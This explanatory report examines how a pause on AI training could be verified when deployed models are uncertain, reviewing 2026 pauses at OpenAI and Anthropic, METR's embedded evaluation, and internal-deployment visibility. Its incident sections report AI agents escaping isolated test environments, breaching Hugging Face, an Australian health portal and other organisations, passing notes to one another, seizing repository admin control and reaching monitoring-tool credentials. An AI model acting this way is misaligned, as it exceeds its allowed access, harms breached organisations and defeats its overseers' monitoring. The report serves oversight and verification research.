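# Verifying a pause on AI training when the status of deployed systems is uncertain

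## What is a training pause, and what does it leave running?

A training pause is a commitment to stop some or all training of AI models for a time. The AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic adopted such pauses in 2026, and researchers have proposed longer ones as part of agreements between states. Existing models usually stay in use during a pause.

Suppose two states, A and B, want to negotiate over AI. A orders its laboratories to stop training and asks B to do the same before talks open, and B agrees. A knows about the chatbots that B's companies sell abroad. It suspects that one of B's ministries has a stronger system, but it doesn't know what that system does, how many chips it uses or whether there is a second one. All of these systems keep running when the pause begins. The pause delays B's next model, but A learns nothing from it about the models B already has.

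### The stages of a model's life

Every stage uses compute, the processing capacity of specialised chips. Engineers count the work done in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival powers and divides a laboratory's compute among serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer. At full speed, 50 percent goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. A pause frees the compute used for capability research for other work. The chips stay in place, and a pause on training does not by itself stop anyone from installing more. Gan assumes that installed compute doubles every six months whatever the laboratories do, so it would quadruple during a one-year pause.

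A typical pause stops pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes it as the most expensive and time-consuming stage, and the one that gives a model its foundational capabilities. In November 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that it had moved pre-training of its next model from November to January. Smaller internal research continued, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

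Proposals for agreements between states tend to target the same stage, often by capping the FLOP that a developer may spend on one training run. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use such a cap as a proxy for danger. They would rather tie development to an approved safety case, a reasoned argument that a given system is safe, but they think the science is too young to define one. They add that agreements may later have to cover post-training or inference. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that even a cap below the compute that laboratories commonly use does not pause development, because better data and algorithms keep improving the models that fit under it. For that reason, Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, argues that a durable halt has to cover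 compute, algorithms and data together. One draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), therefore limits research as well as banning large training runs, and has inspectors check the medium-sized runs that it still permits.

Training produces weights, the numbers that make up a model. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model. A training pause does not require anyone to delete the weights.

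Developers then train the model further. Much of this post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. An interview with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on the Dwarkesh Podcast mentions Excel, PowerPoint and web browsing as skills that laboratories build this way. Whether a pause stops post-training depends on its wording. Anthropic's delay applied to the pre-training of one model, and the company has been revising its reinforcement-learning environments in the meantime. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced a broader pause in September 2026. Boston 25 News' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, an Associated Press story, describes a pause in training the latest models, which is wide enough to include post-training. In the case of A and B, a pause that names only pre-training would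 let B keep improving its existing models, because post-training starts from finished weights.

Inference means running the trained model to produce outputs. It does not change the weights, and a typical pause does not limit it. Nor does a typical pause limit the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Programmers can rewrite a scaffold without training anything. A model in a suitable scaffold becomes an agent, which Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, defines in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026) as a system that can use tools and try to fulfil a goal.

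Gan's model puts the division between what stops and what goes on into one line. The danger of a catastrophe at any moment, λ, is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt] · e^(−S)

Here F is the capability of the most advanced model and S is the accumulated stock of safety knowledge. The term h is the danger of having a model of that capability in use, and k is the danger of training a stronger one with unknown properties. A pause sets dF/dt to zero, so the second term vanishes. The first term remains and falls only as safety research raises S. In Gan's calibration, a year of such research at the ordinary rate cuts the first term to about 36 percent of its original size. The calibration also assumes, without any measurement, that the two terms contribute equally to the total risk of unpaused development. The more of the danger someone attributes to systems already in use, such as those B's ministry runs,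 the less they will expect a pause to reduce it.

### The forms a deployed system takes

A deployed system is a model in use, together with its software and tools. The chatbots most people know are one of several kinds.

- Public service. Anyone can open an account and test the system. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) makes the point for a general audience: companies could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow, and people could still use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as they do now.
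- Release to selected customers. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, describes US authorities using export controls to settle which American models go to the general public, which go only to approved users and which go to nobody.
- Internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before any release. This includes using the newest model to help build its successor. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait before it does that, although it will use models it has cleared for internal work in safety and security research during the two weeks.
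- State or military use. Outsiders may see no product at all. According to Straight Arrow News' *China weighs pulling AI models as US reliance comes into focus*, a discussion among Chinese officials in May 2026 included a tier of models so sensitive that developers could not release them publicly or could offer them only at home.
- Published weights. Many Chinese developers let anyone download their models, and American firms build on them; MacCarthy mentions Airbnb's use of Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. The developer cannot call the copies back.
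- Stolen copies. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* counts theft of weights by spies among the ways in which a country that trails can keep up. The thief then has a working model that it never trained, and the owner may not know.
- Agents outside their operator's intended limits. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents that were searching US government websites came across developer keys at the Department of Education, and in another case took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. Nobody had told them to do either.

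One set of weights can take several of these forms at once, so A could not determine what B has deployed, or where, from a list of B's models alone.

### Pause, pacing, ban and limits on use

People use the word "pause" loosely. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable" in the same essay that disclosed Anthropic's pre-training delay. A LessWrong post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), called that delay a pause, a word Amodei had avoided using for it. Both usages are defensible, because Amodei was rejecting a general halt to progress, while Anthropic's delay is a narrow training pause that covers one stage of training for one model at one company.

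In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei calls for "pacing", asking developers to slow the growth of capabilities enough for risk prevention to keep up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, define the term more precisely as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a specified level of capability. A pause can be one tool of pacing, but pacing itself allows training to continue at a chosen speed. Leicht (2026), who regards an outright pause as a blunder, complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knows how pacing would actually work. ChinaTalk's article counts limits on compute or on automated AI research as pacing, but not holding a finished model back for longer before release, because capabilities would still grow just as fast internally.

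A ban has no planned end. For example, a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026).

A limit on deployment restricts the use of a model that already exists. Some laws already provide for this kind of halt. *The Law of Stop* (2026) reviews forty legal instruments and records who may order a stop and what the order applies to. Under the European Union's AI Act, it applies to the AI system. California requires a licensee to stop using a system that no longer carries the required disclosure of provenance. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require a provider to stop producing and transmitting illegal content and to correct the fault by measures such as training the model further. Because a halt on outputs can lead to more training, and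 a halt on training can leave all outputs unaffected, a state that wants both to stop has to ask for both.

### Who imposes the pause, and what they can see

The simplest case is a company that pauses its own training. It knows its schedule, its chips, its weights and, if it keeps good records, its internal deployments. It knows much less about copies held by thieves or downloaders, and its own agents can act in ways it didn't expect. Outsiders know even less. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, notes that Anthropic's own documents are the only source for both the original November date and the delay.

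A government that pauses training at its own companies can demand documents, send auditors and punish false statements, so it can learn about internal deployment if its laws cover it. Amodei's proposals for federal legislation would require a risk assessment when a company starts training a new frontier model and again when it starts using one internally. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* warns that developers' reports do not replace outside oversight. Even so, the government has courts and police, and the companies are on its territory.

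If state A demands that a rival, state B, pause training as a condition for talks, A has none of this. It can try B's public products and download any weights that B's companies publish. Beyond that, it depends on satellite images, open sources and its intelligence services, whose findings are hard to show to a third party. Its access to B's models may also shrink. If China does restrict its strongest models to domestic use, American observers will no longer be able to test them freely.

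A demand for a pause can look like a manoeuvre. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that at talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security advisor, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally view American proposals to limit a capability "as being a trap". One remedy is a collective pause. A text from Fudan University in Shanghai describes a proposal for well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop together, on the same conditions and subject to effective verification.

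### The vocabulary of checking

Scher and Thiergart define verification as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the agreed rules, typically by detecting violations. Suppose that on the first day of the pause, B gives A a baseline declaration listing three data centres, 40,000 AI chips, two models, and where each model runs. A's inspectors verify the number of chips by visiting and counting them. Verification that continues over time is called monitoring, and the inspectors do this by leaving cameras at the doors to make sure that no counted chip goes elsewhere.

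A can doubt whether B's declaration is correct and whether it is complete. It is correct if what it states is true, so that the inspectors find 40,000 chips and the two models are what B claims they are. A third model in the ministry would make it incomplete even if everything it stated were true. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the checking of compute in much the same way, into verifying that declared uses are what the party says and verifying that no undeclared uses exist, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. The paper covers only uses that occupy thousands of AI chips for several months. One copy of a finished model can run on far fewer, so B could pass both tests while the ministry's system went undetected.

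Breakout is a return to the forbidden activity, secretly or openly, to gain a lead. B might restart pre-training in an undeclared fourth data centre, or it might announce that it is leaving the arrangement. The response window is the time A has to respond before B's gain becomes decisive. In Gan's illustrative calibration, a rival that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, and the window is that catch-up time minus the time the leader takes to act. If both sides honour the pause for two years, growth in compute cuts the catch-up time to 5.74 months. To calculate its own window, A would need to know how far behind B was when the pause began.

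## What have the AI pauses so far let outsiders confirm?

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its strongest model, about a week earlier. More than 30,000 people signed the letter. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all the key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. The letter did not specify how the pause would be verified. The institute suggested judging a system's power by the amount of computation used to train it, which an inspector could try to count. But OpenAI had not published that figure for GPT-4, so outsiders did not know how much computation would exceed the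 limit.

No general pause followed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the next month that the company was not training GPT-5 and "won't for some time". This may well have been true, but the public had no way to check it.

The pauses of 2026 were much narrower than the one the signatories asked for. OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work twice, without waiting for anyone else, and Anthropic added a rule about how soon a new model may help build its successors. As far as the public record shows, no outside body has confirmed that either company did what it announced.

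| Pause | Declared scope | What could continue | Who outside could check | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Two weeks without reinforcement learning on models meant for deployment; largest planned frontier run on hold | Pre-training, other research, public use of ChatGPT | Nobody, as far as the public knows | OpenAI restarted the frontier run on 28 August |
| Anthropic, July and August | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments | Other training, public use of Claude | Outside partners could notice that evaluations had stopped | After several weeks for the environments, by Anthropic's account |
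| OpenAI, from September | Training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models | Work on weaker models, inference without tools | Nobody, as far as the public knows; anyone could see that a planned release did not happen | No end date; unclear whether it has ended |
| Anthropic, from November | Pre-training of its next model, moved to January | Smaller research, post-training, public use of Claude | Possibly six evaluators inside the company | Due to end in January; Anthropic may extend it |
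| Anthropic's 14-day wait, announced 30 November | Use of a new frontier model to make later models more capable | Safety and security work with the new model | Possibly the same six evaluators | No planned end; Anthropic may lengthen the wait |

### The pauses of summer and autumn

OpenAI's two-week pause in August followed an attack by its agents on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the company moved resources towards safety at the same time. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, OpenAI used the two weeks to harden its research environments and extend its monitoring. The company's announcement, which PYMNTS quotes, used the past tense ("we temporarily slowed the pace of scaling"), so the public heard of the halt only once it was under way or already over. Without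 the announcement, outsiders would have struggled to notice the pause, because AI companies do not publish training calendars and a two-week delay can easily fall within the ordinary variation between releases. OpenAI's own post, *Path to Astra* (2026), gives the date it restarted the large run.

On 30 July, after reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs, Anthropic reported that Claude had hacked three organisations, which it declined to identify. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists this among the year's incidents. Anthropic halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities. For several weeks it also paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, the practice settings in which a model attempts tasks. It described both steps in a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Its partners in the external tests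 would presumably have noticed that the tests had stopped. The training environments had no comparable outside observers, and readers of the post could not tell which environments Anthropic counted as higher-risk.

OpenAI's September pause had the widest scope. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) quotes the company as pausing "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. This is the only pause that restricted what a whole class of finished models could do, so it comes closest to the problem of state A and state B. However, OpenAI itself decided which models belonged to the class. On 28 September the company also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. Outsiders could confirm that by checking whether the model was available, but its absence was weak evidence that training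 had stopped, because a company can keep improving a model it doesn't sell.

It is unclear whether the September pause has ended. OpenAI told the press that it would resume training once it was confident of having additional safeguards, but gave no date. In November its president, Greg Brockman, said that the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* connects his remark with the Hugging Face attack, but the remark concerned engineering projects and does not settle whether training has resumed. In the same coverage, Altman argued that AI companies should not operate with so little understanding of one another's development practices. If he is right about how little they understand, even OpenAI's closest competitors may not know whether it has resumed training.

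### Anthropic's postponed run

Amodei has given more detail about the November postponement than either company gave about the earlier pauses. He said no incident prompted it. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he called a six-week delay "substantial" because American developers are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to twelve months. Dozens of engineers have moved from extending the models' capabilities to safety, monitoring and related work, and UA.News reports that more than 100 others are moving too. Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters, which makes the weights harder to steal, and says it has dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale research is continuing and will make up some of the lost time.

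A postponement is harder to confirm than a halt, because an outsider has to establish both that no large run began in November and that one would have begun otherwise. Big engineering projects are sometimes delayed for ordinary reasons, such as late hardware or unfinished data, and a company could present such a delay as caution. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this, but its announcement would have read the same if it had.

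The stock market offers little evidence that the delay cost Anthropic enough to suggest it was not just for show. Anthropic had been a listed company since 19 November, and its shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day of the announcement. Investors may have had other reasons to buy, but they evidently did not see a six-week delay as a crippling loss. The listing itself offers some reassurance, because a company that misleads its shareholders about something this important risks being sued.

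UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and recently suspended the release of new frontier models to the general public. Customers can see whether Anthropic releases a new model, but not how widely its staff are using an unreleased one.

The 14-day wait after a model finishes training is also a limit on use. It is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build stronger AI systems. Amodei compares the wait to the control rods in a nuclear reactor. He recommends 60 to 90 days, and UNN attributes the difference to pressure from competitors and investors. To check the rule, an outsider would need to know which day training ended and which day researchers first used the model for capability work, and would need a way to distinguish that work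 from safety research.

### What METR can see inside Anthropic

Embedded evaluators, independent assessors with continuing, employee-like access inside an AI company, are best placed to learn such dates. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had taken in six from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, they have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Their access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, though it generally tries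 to share such details when the stakes justify it. METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the six evaluators' work.

METR may publish its findings on risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories it set in advance. If METR thinks a redaction is excessive, it can say so publicly without revealing the withheld text. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is on the lowest of three tiers of access, where an evaluator does a narrow investigation and needs approval to publish.

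Anthropic says it aims to give its evaluators access to information about training and safeguards, so the six may well be able to find out whether the postponed pre-training run has started. It is less certain that they could tell the public, because Anthropic regards details of training and computing power as trade secrets. Neither organisation has publicly given the team the job of confirming the delay or the 14-day wait. The team's task is to assess risk and safety practices, and a company might do well or badly on these regardless of when its next training run starts.

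The team of six is also small. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that keeping up with the risk reviews, training records and incident reports would take most of the team's capacity, leaving some material unread. He was commenting from outside and had no evidence of how the team spends its time, but his worry is reasonable for a pause, which someone would have to monitor continuously. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own evaluators, and Toner told WBOI that voluntary auditors are "a little bit at the mercy of the company". She thinks the government should at least certify them.

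### METR's November report

METR published its main findings so far on Anthropic on 5 November. They came from a project that began well before the embedded evaluations and is separate from them, according to a post by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR examined whether Anthropic's progress had sped up and how much of any speed-up came from AI itself. It worked on the question from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

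The researchers saw a great deal of internal information. METR's own list, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute in many areas, spending on AI agents, and about 15 interviews with key staff. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic turned down a small number of requests for data.

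METR estimated that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Anthropic's own index of benchmark results gives a factor of 1.9 since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the acceleration, roughly 80 percent by its guess, to the use of AI in research. The index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify. Growth in the earlier period may also have been unusually slow. METR gave very little weight to informal polls in which employees estimated that AI made them around 12 times as productive.

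None of this can show that Anthropic kept its November postponement, because METR stopped work on 29 October and the run was scheduled for November. The report does help estimate how much progress Anthropic could make in six weeks. METR's central estimate is that six weeks of development at Anthropic now yield about as much progress as twelve weeks did before October 2025, with a range of eight to eighteen weeks. The postponement forgoes only part of that progress, because other research continues.

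METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. An outsider who tracked only Anthropic's training compute would therefore have missed it, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to verify a pause by counting chips.

METR also learned of three unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, under the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. These dates are too imprecise to check compliance with a 14-day rule, but they help show how much it would restrict research. If strong new models keep arriving every month or two, a two-week wait keeps each one out of capability research for a noticeable part of its time as the newest model. A wait of 60 to 90 days would often outlast that time, so Anthropic's researchers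 would almost always be working with an older model. This assumes that the rule would cover all three models, which is not certain.

The strongest case for giving outsiders access to internal data comes from METR's disagreement with Anthropic. METR compared the risk report Anthropic published in August with a private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Someone with only the public report would have underestimated the acceleration.

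An outside reader is not much better off now, however. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything non-public, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is serious, since publishing the full evidence might speed up the progress that a pause is supposed to slow. A government could read the evidence without making it public, and thezvi wants Congress to subpoena the unredacted report. That would work for American officials with an American company, but a foreign government has no such power.

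Redaction need not remove this much from a report. Earlier in the year, METR had assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes it, so readers know roughly how much is missing. The embedded team's terms, with their narrow categories for redaction, should also leave more for outsiders to read than the November project did, but a report on the timing of a training run would be a hard test of those terms.

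### Statement, observation and proof

When Anthropic announces that it has moved a training run to January, both the announcement and the other evidence on offer, such as the number of engineers who changed teams, come from the company whose conduct is in question. This is true even though the announcement may be sincere and precise, and the company may have much to lose by lying.

If an evaluator looks at Anthropic's clusters and finds no large pre-training run, that is stronger evidence than Anthropic's word alone, because the evaluator has different interests. Its value depends on where the evaluator could look, for how long, and whether they would have recognised a run that someone had split up or renamed. For everyone else, it also depends on how much they trust the evaluator. METR says of its November report that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

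For the purposes of an agreement, proof is evidence that a sceptic can examine and find sufficient without taking the word of the company or its evaluator. It has to rule out the serious alternatives, but it need not be mathematically certain.

Anthropic argued in a risk report that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. In a review published in May 2026, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but judged the report's evidence inadequate to establish it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used the model, and METR objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration in AI research. By November, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. That estimate concerns newer models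 and doesn't overturn the conclusion about Opus 4.6, but it shows that the possibility of acceleration was worth examining.

Proving that the run was postponed would require a plan, dated before the decision, that shows a November start, along with usage records for the chips the run would have used. It would also require accounting for every other cluster large enough for the run, since records from one site don't cover another. The six METR evaluators might be able to gather much of this inside Anthropic, but it is unclear how much of it they could show to anyone else.

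State A would be in a weaker position. Suppose B responds to A's demand for a pause by inviting evaluators into its main laboratory, on the terms that Anthropic gave METR for the November report. B chooses the evaluators and the laboratory, declines some of the evaluators' requests and redacts most of the evidence behind their conclusions. The evaluators report in good faith that they found no forbidden training, but they were never asked to examine the ministry's system.

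## Why might the party that pauses training not know what is deployed?

B's ministry keeps its system secret, but a party can also miss a deployed system that nobody is hiding. Developers have been slow to notice what their own agents were doing, and governments see little of the models that companies use internally. States know even less about their rivals' models, and nobody has a list of everyone who runs published or stolen weights. A baseline declaration can therefore be wrong even if every signatory is honest.

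### What developers knew about their own agents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, without internet access, but they escaped and broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July as the work of "an autonomous AI agent". It did not yet know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. After an alert on 19 July, OpenAI's staff investigated one of their evaluations, and on 20 July they found evidence that the attackers were OpenAI's agents.

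People at OpenAI had part of the explanation for 55 days before the company put it together. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent first left a note for others on 12 May, on a software repository inside the research network. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed these notes and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the agents, but the staff on call advised that the evaluation did not have to stop. On 5 July, responders discovered that someone had gained administrator control of the repository. They took it offline and rebuilt it, and the cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. The leaders of incident response did not yet understand what the agents' messages meant.

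Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also got into OpenAI's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. A developer that relies on such a tool to monitor its agents has to prevent them from accessing it.

The breach at Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, took longer to discover. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending accessed non-public files on Medicare's statistics portal. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that OpenAI discovered this on 11 August. By then the company was searching through billions of agent runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. On 10 September it emailed the Australian agency that runs the portal. OpenAI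 says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email. The Australian government is investigating why its own systems did not detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

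Anthropic discovered its three breaches, the earliest dating from April, because OpenAI had disclosed its own. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began searching its stored evaluation runs on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and had identified all three breaches by the next day. It notified the organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. Neither of the two organisations it managed to reach had noticed the breach.

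| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found out | Delay | When the developer told those affected | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 7 days from the end of the attack | 20 July | 7 days |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | About 11 August | 54 days | 10 September | 84 days |
| Earliest Anthropic breach | April | 24 July | 85 to 114 days, depending on the day in April | 27 July | 88 to 117 days |

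OpenAI has said that its research workloads often ran without the safeguards that protect its public products. It monitored its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble mostly when staff used them for coding, and much less in research. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company is judging its own improvements with hindsight, but the estimate suggests that evidence was available before the breach.

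Anthropic ran its tests in an environment supplied by an outside partner, Irregular. Each side misunderstood what the other had set up, and neither knew that the machines had live internet access. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand, watching the logs in real time, or reading more of the transcripts could have prevented the breaches or made them less likely.

These incidents are mainly evidence about what agents did, but that is hard to separate from the chips, models and deployments that a baseline declaration lists. If OpenAI had declared on 1 July that its cyber evaluations ran without internet access, it would have described its design accurately, but the declaration would have been false because agents had been reaching the internet since May.

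By 23 July, OpenAI staff reported that they had shut down every workload that used the family of models behind the attack. On 29 July, the company shut down one more, a checkpoint (a saved version of a model) with little traffic. Its list of running models had stayed incomplete for six days during an emergency, even though it had full access to its own systems and strong reason to search them thoroughly. A declaration that covers a whole company, or all the companies in a country, will probably contain more such omissions.

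### What governments can see inside companies

Australia found out about the Medicare breach because the company responsible sent an email. Governments similarly depend on AI companies to tell them what the companies have deployed internally.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) defines an internally deployed model as one that carries out "privileged tasks" such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models or maintaining the systems that train them. Earlier writers had reserved the term for models that only the developer could use. The newer definition also includes publicly sold models that do this work, which makes it useful for working out what a pause leaves running. A regulator can buy access to such a model and test it thoroughly without learning that the developer lets it work on its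 successor's training pipeline for hours with nobody reviewing the results.

Companies use other models internally before the public has heard of them. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), this appears to have happened with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 and with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The interval before release can last months. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and further development before it released GPT-4, though it is unclear from that figure how much its staff used the model during that time.

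Some models are used inside a company and never released. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. A second unreleased OpenAI model, from the same family as GPT-6 Astra, regained administrator access to the company's internal repository on 19 July. An internal test model at Anthropic carried out one of that company's three breaches. The companies mentioned all three models in their accounts of what went wrong, and outsiders might never have heard of them without the accidents.

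A public release makes a model visible, because customers use it, competitors test it and journalists write about it. Most legal duties also begin at release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that governments consequently lack basic visibility into systems that companies use only internally. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, notes that neither California's nor New York's law on frontier AI would have required OpenAI to disclose the July attack.

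Voluntary disclosures are too general to show what is deployed. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that seven developers disclose the stages through which they release a model. Google, for instance, explains that it may start with internal testing, then release the model to trusted outside testers, and then to a small portion of its users. An official can learn the usual order of release from this, but not which models are in internal testing now, how capable they are or what they are being used for.

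Even a government that demanded this information might not get a full answer. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that nobody outside the companies knows whether they test internal systems as systematically as the ones they release. If they don't, a company could hand over all the information it has and still be unable to say what its newest model can do.

Some researchers expect companies to keep a growing share of their systems hidden. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports on interviews in which 20 people gave a clear answer about models able to do AI research. Half expected companies to keep such models internal, and only four expected a public release. One participant thought companies would train a large model, keep it to themselves, and use it to train cheaper models for customers, a process called distillation. A regulator who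 tested the product would then be testing a weaker model than the one the company had kept. The sample is small and these are predictions, but companies have a sound commercial reason to keep their best research models internal, since they can benefit from them without teaching competitors anything.

Information also moves slowly within a government. About 36 hours after OpenAI's email arrived, the agency that runs the Medicare portal found it in an inbox meant for tips from the public. The agency took until 15 September to confirm the weakness and inform Australia's digital intelligence agency. The prime minister's office and the national AI Safety Institute heard on 19 September, nine days after the email, though nobody in this chain was trying to keep it secret. During talks over a pause, a country's negotiators could easily be unaware of something another part of their government had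 known for a week.

### What a state can infer about a rival

If a public chatbot from B solves a hard problem, state A knows that B can do at least that much. It doesn't know how much more B can do with unreleased models. A can't reliably estimate this by assuming, from the American record, that B's best internal model is some months ahead of its best product. The delay before release was six months for GPT-4 but indefinite for OpenAI's research prototype, and B's companies may have different release practices.

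A can learn more from published weights than from a chatbot. Its engineers can run the model on their own machines, give it their own tools and train it further to see what it becomes capable of, and the developer can neither watch the tests nor limit them. The engineers will then know that model very well, but they still won't know who in B is using it.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study of how models spread, proposes recording four dates for each model: when the developer announces it, when the developer offers access on its own servers, when the developer publishes the weights, and when a particular user starts using it. The Chinese company Moonshot opened access to Kimi K3 when it announced the model, and published the weights eleven days later. A can collect the first three dates from public sources, but for B's ministry it needs the fourth, which a ministry has no reason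 to publish.

The remaining way to learn what is deployed is through intelligence. The Institute for Progress wants American agencies to direct more of their collection at Chinese regulators, laboratory executives, leading researchers, the laboratories' computer systems and chip companies, and to bring the analysts together in one organisation. This could produce valuable information, such as the name of an unreleased model from an intercepted message, or its test results from a source in a laboratory.

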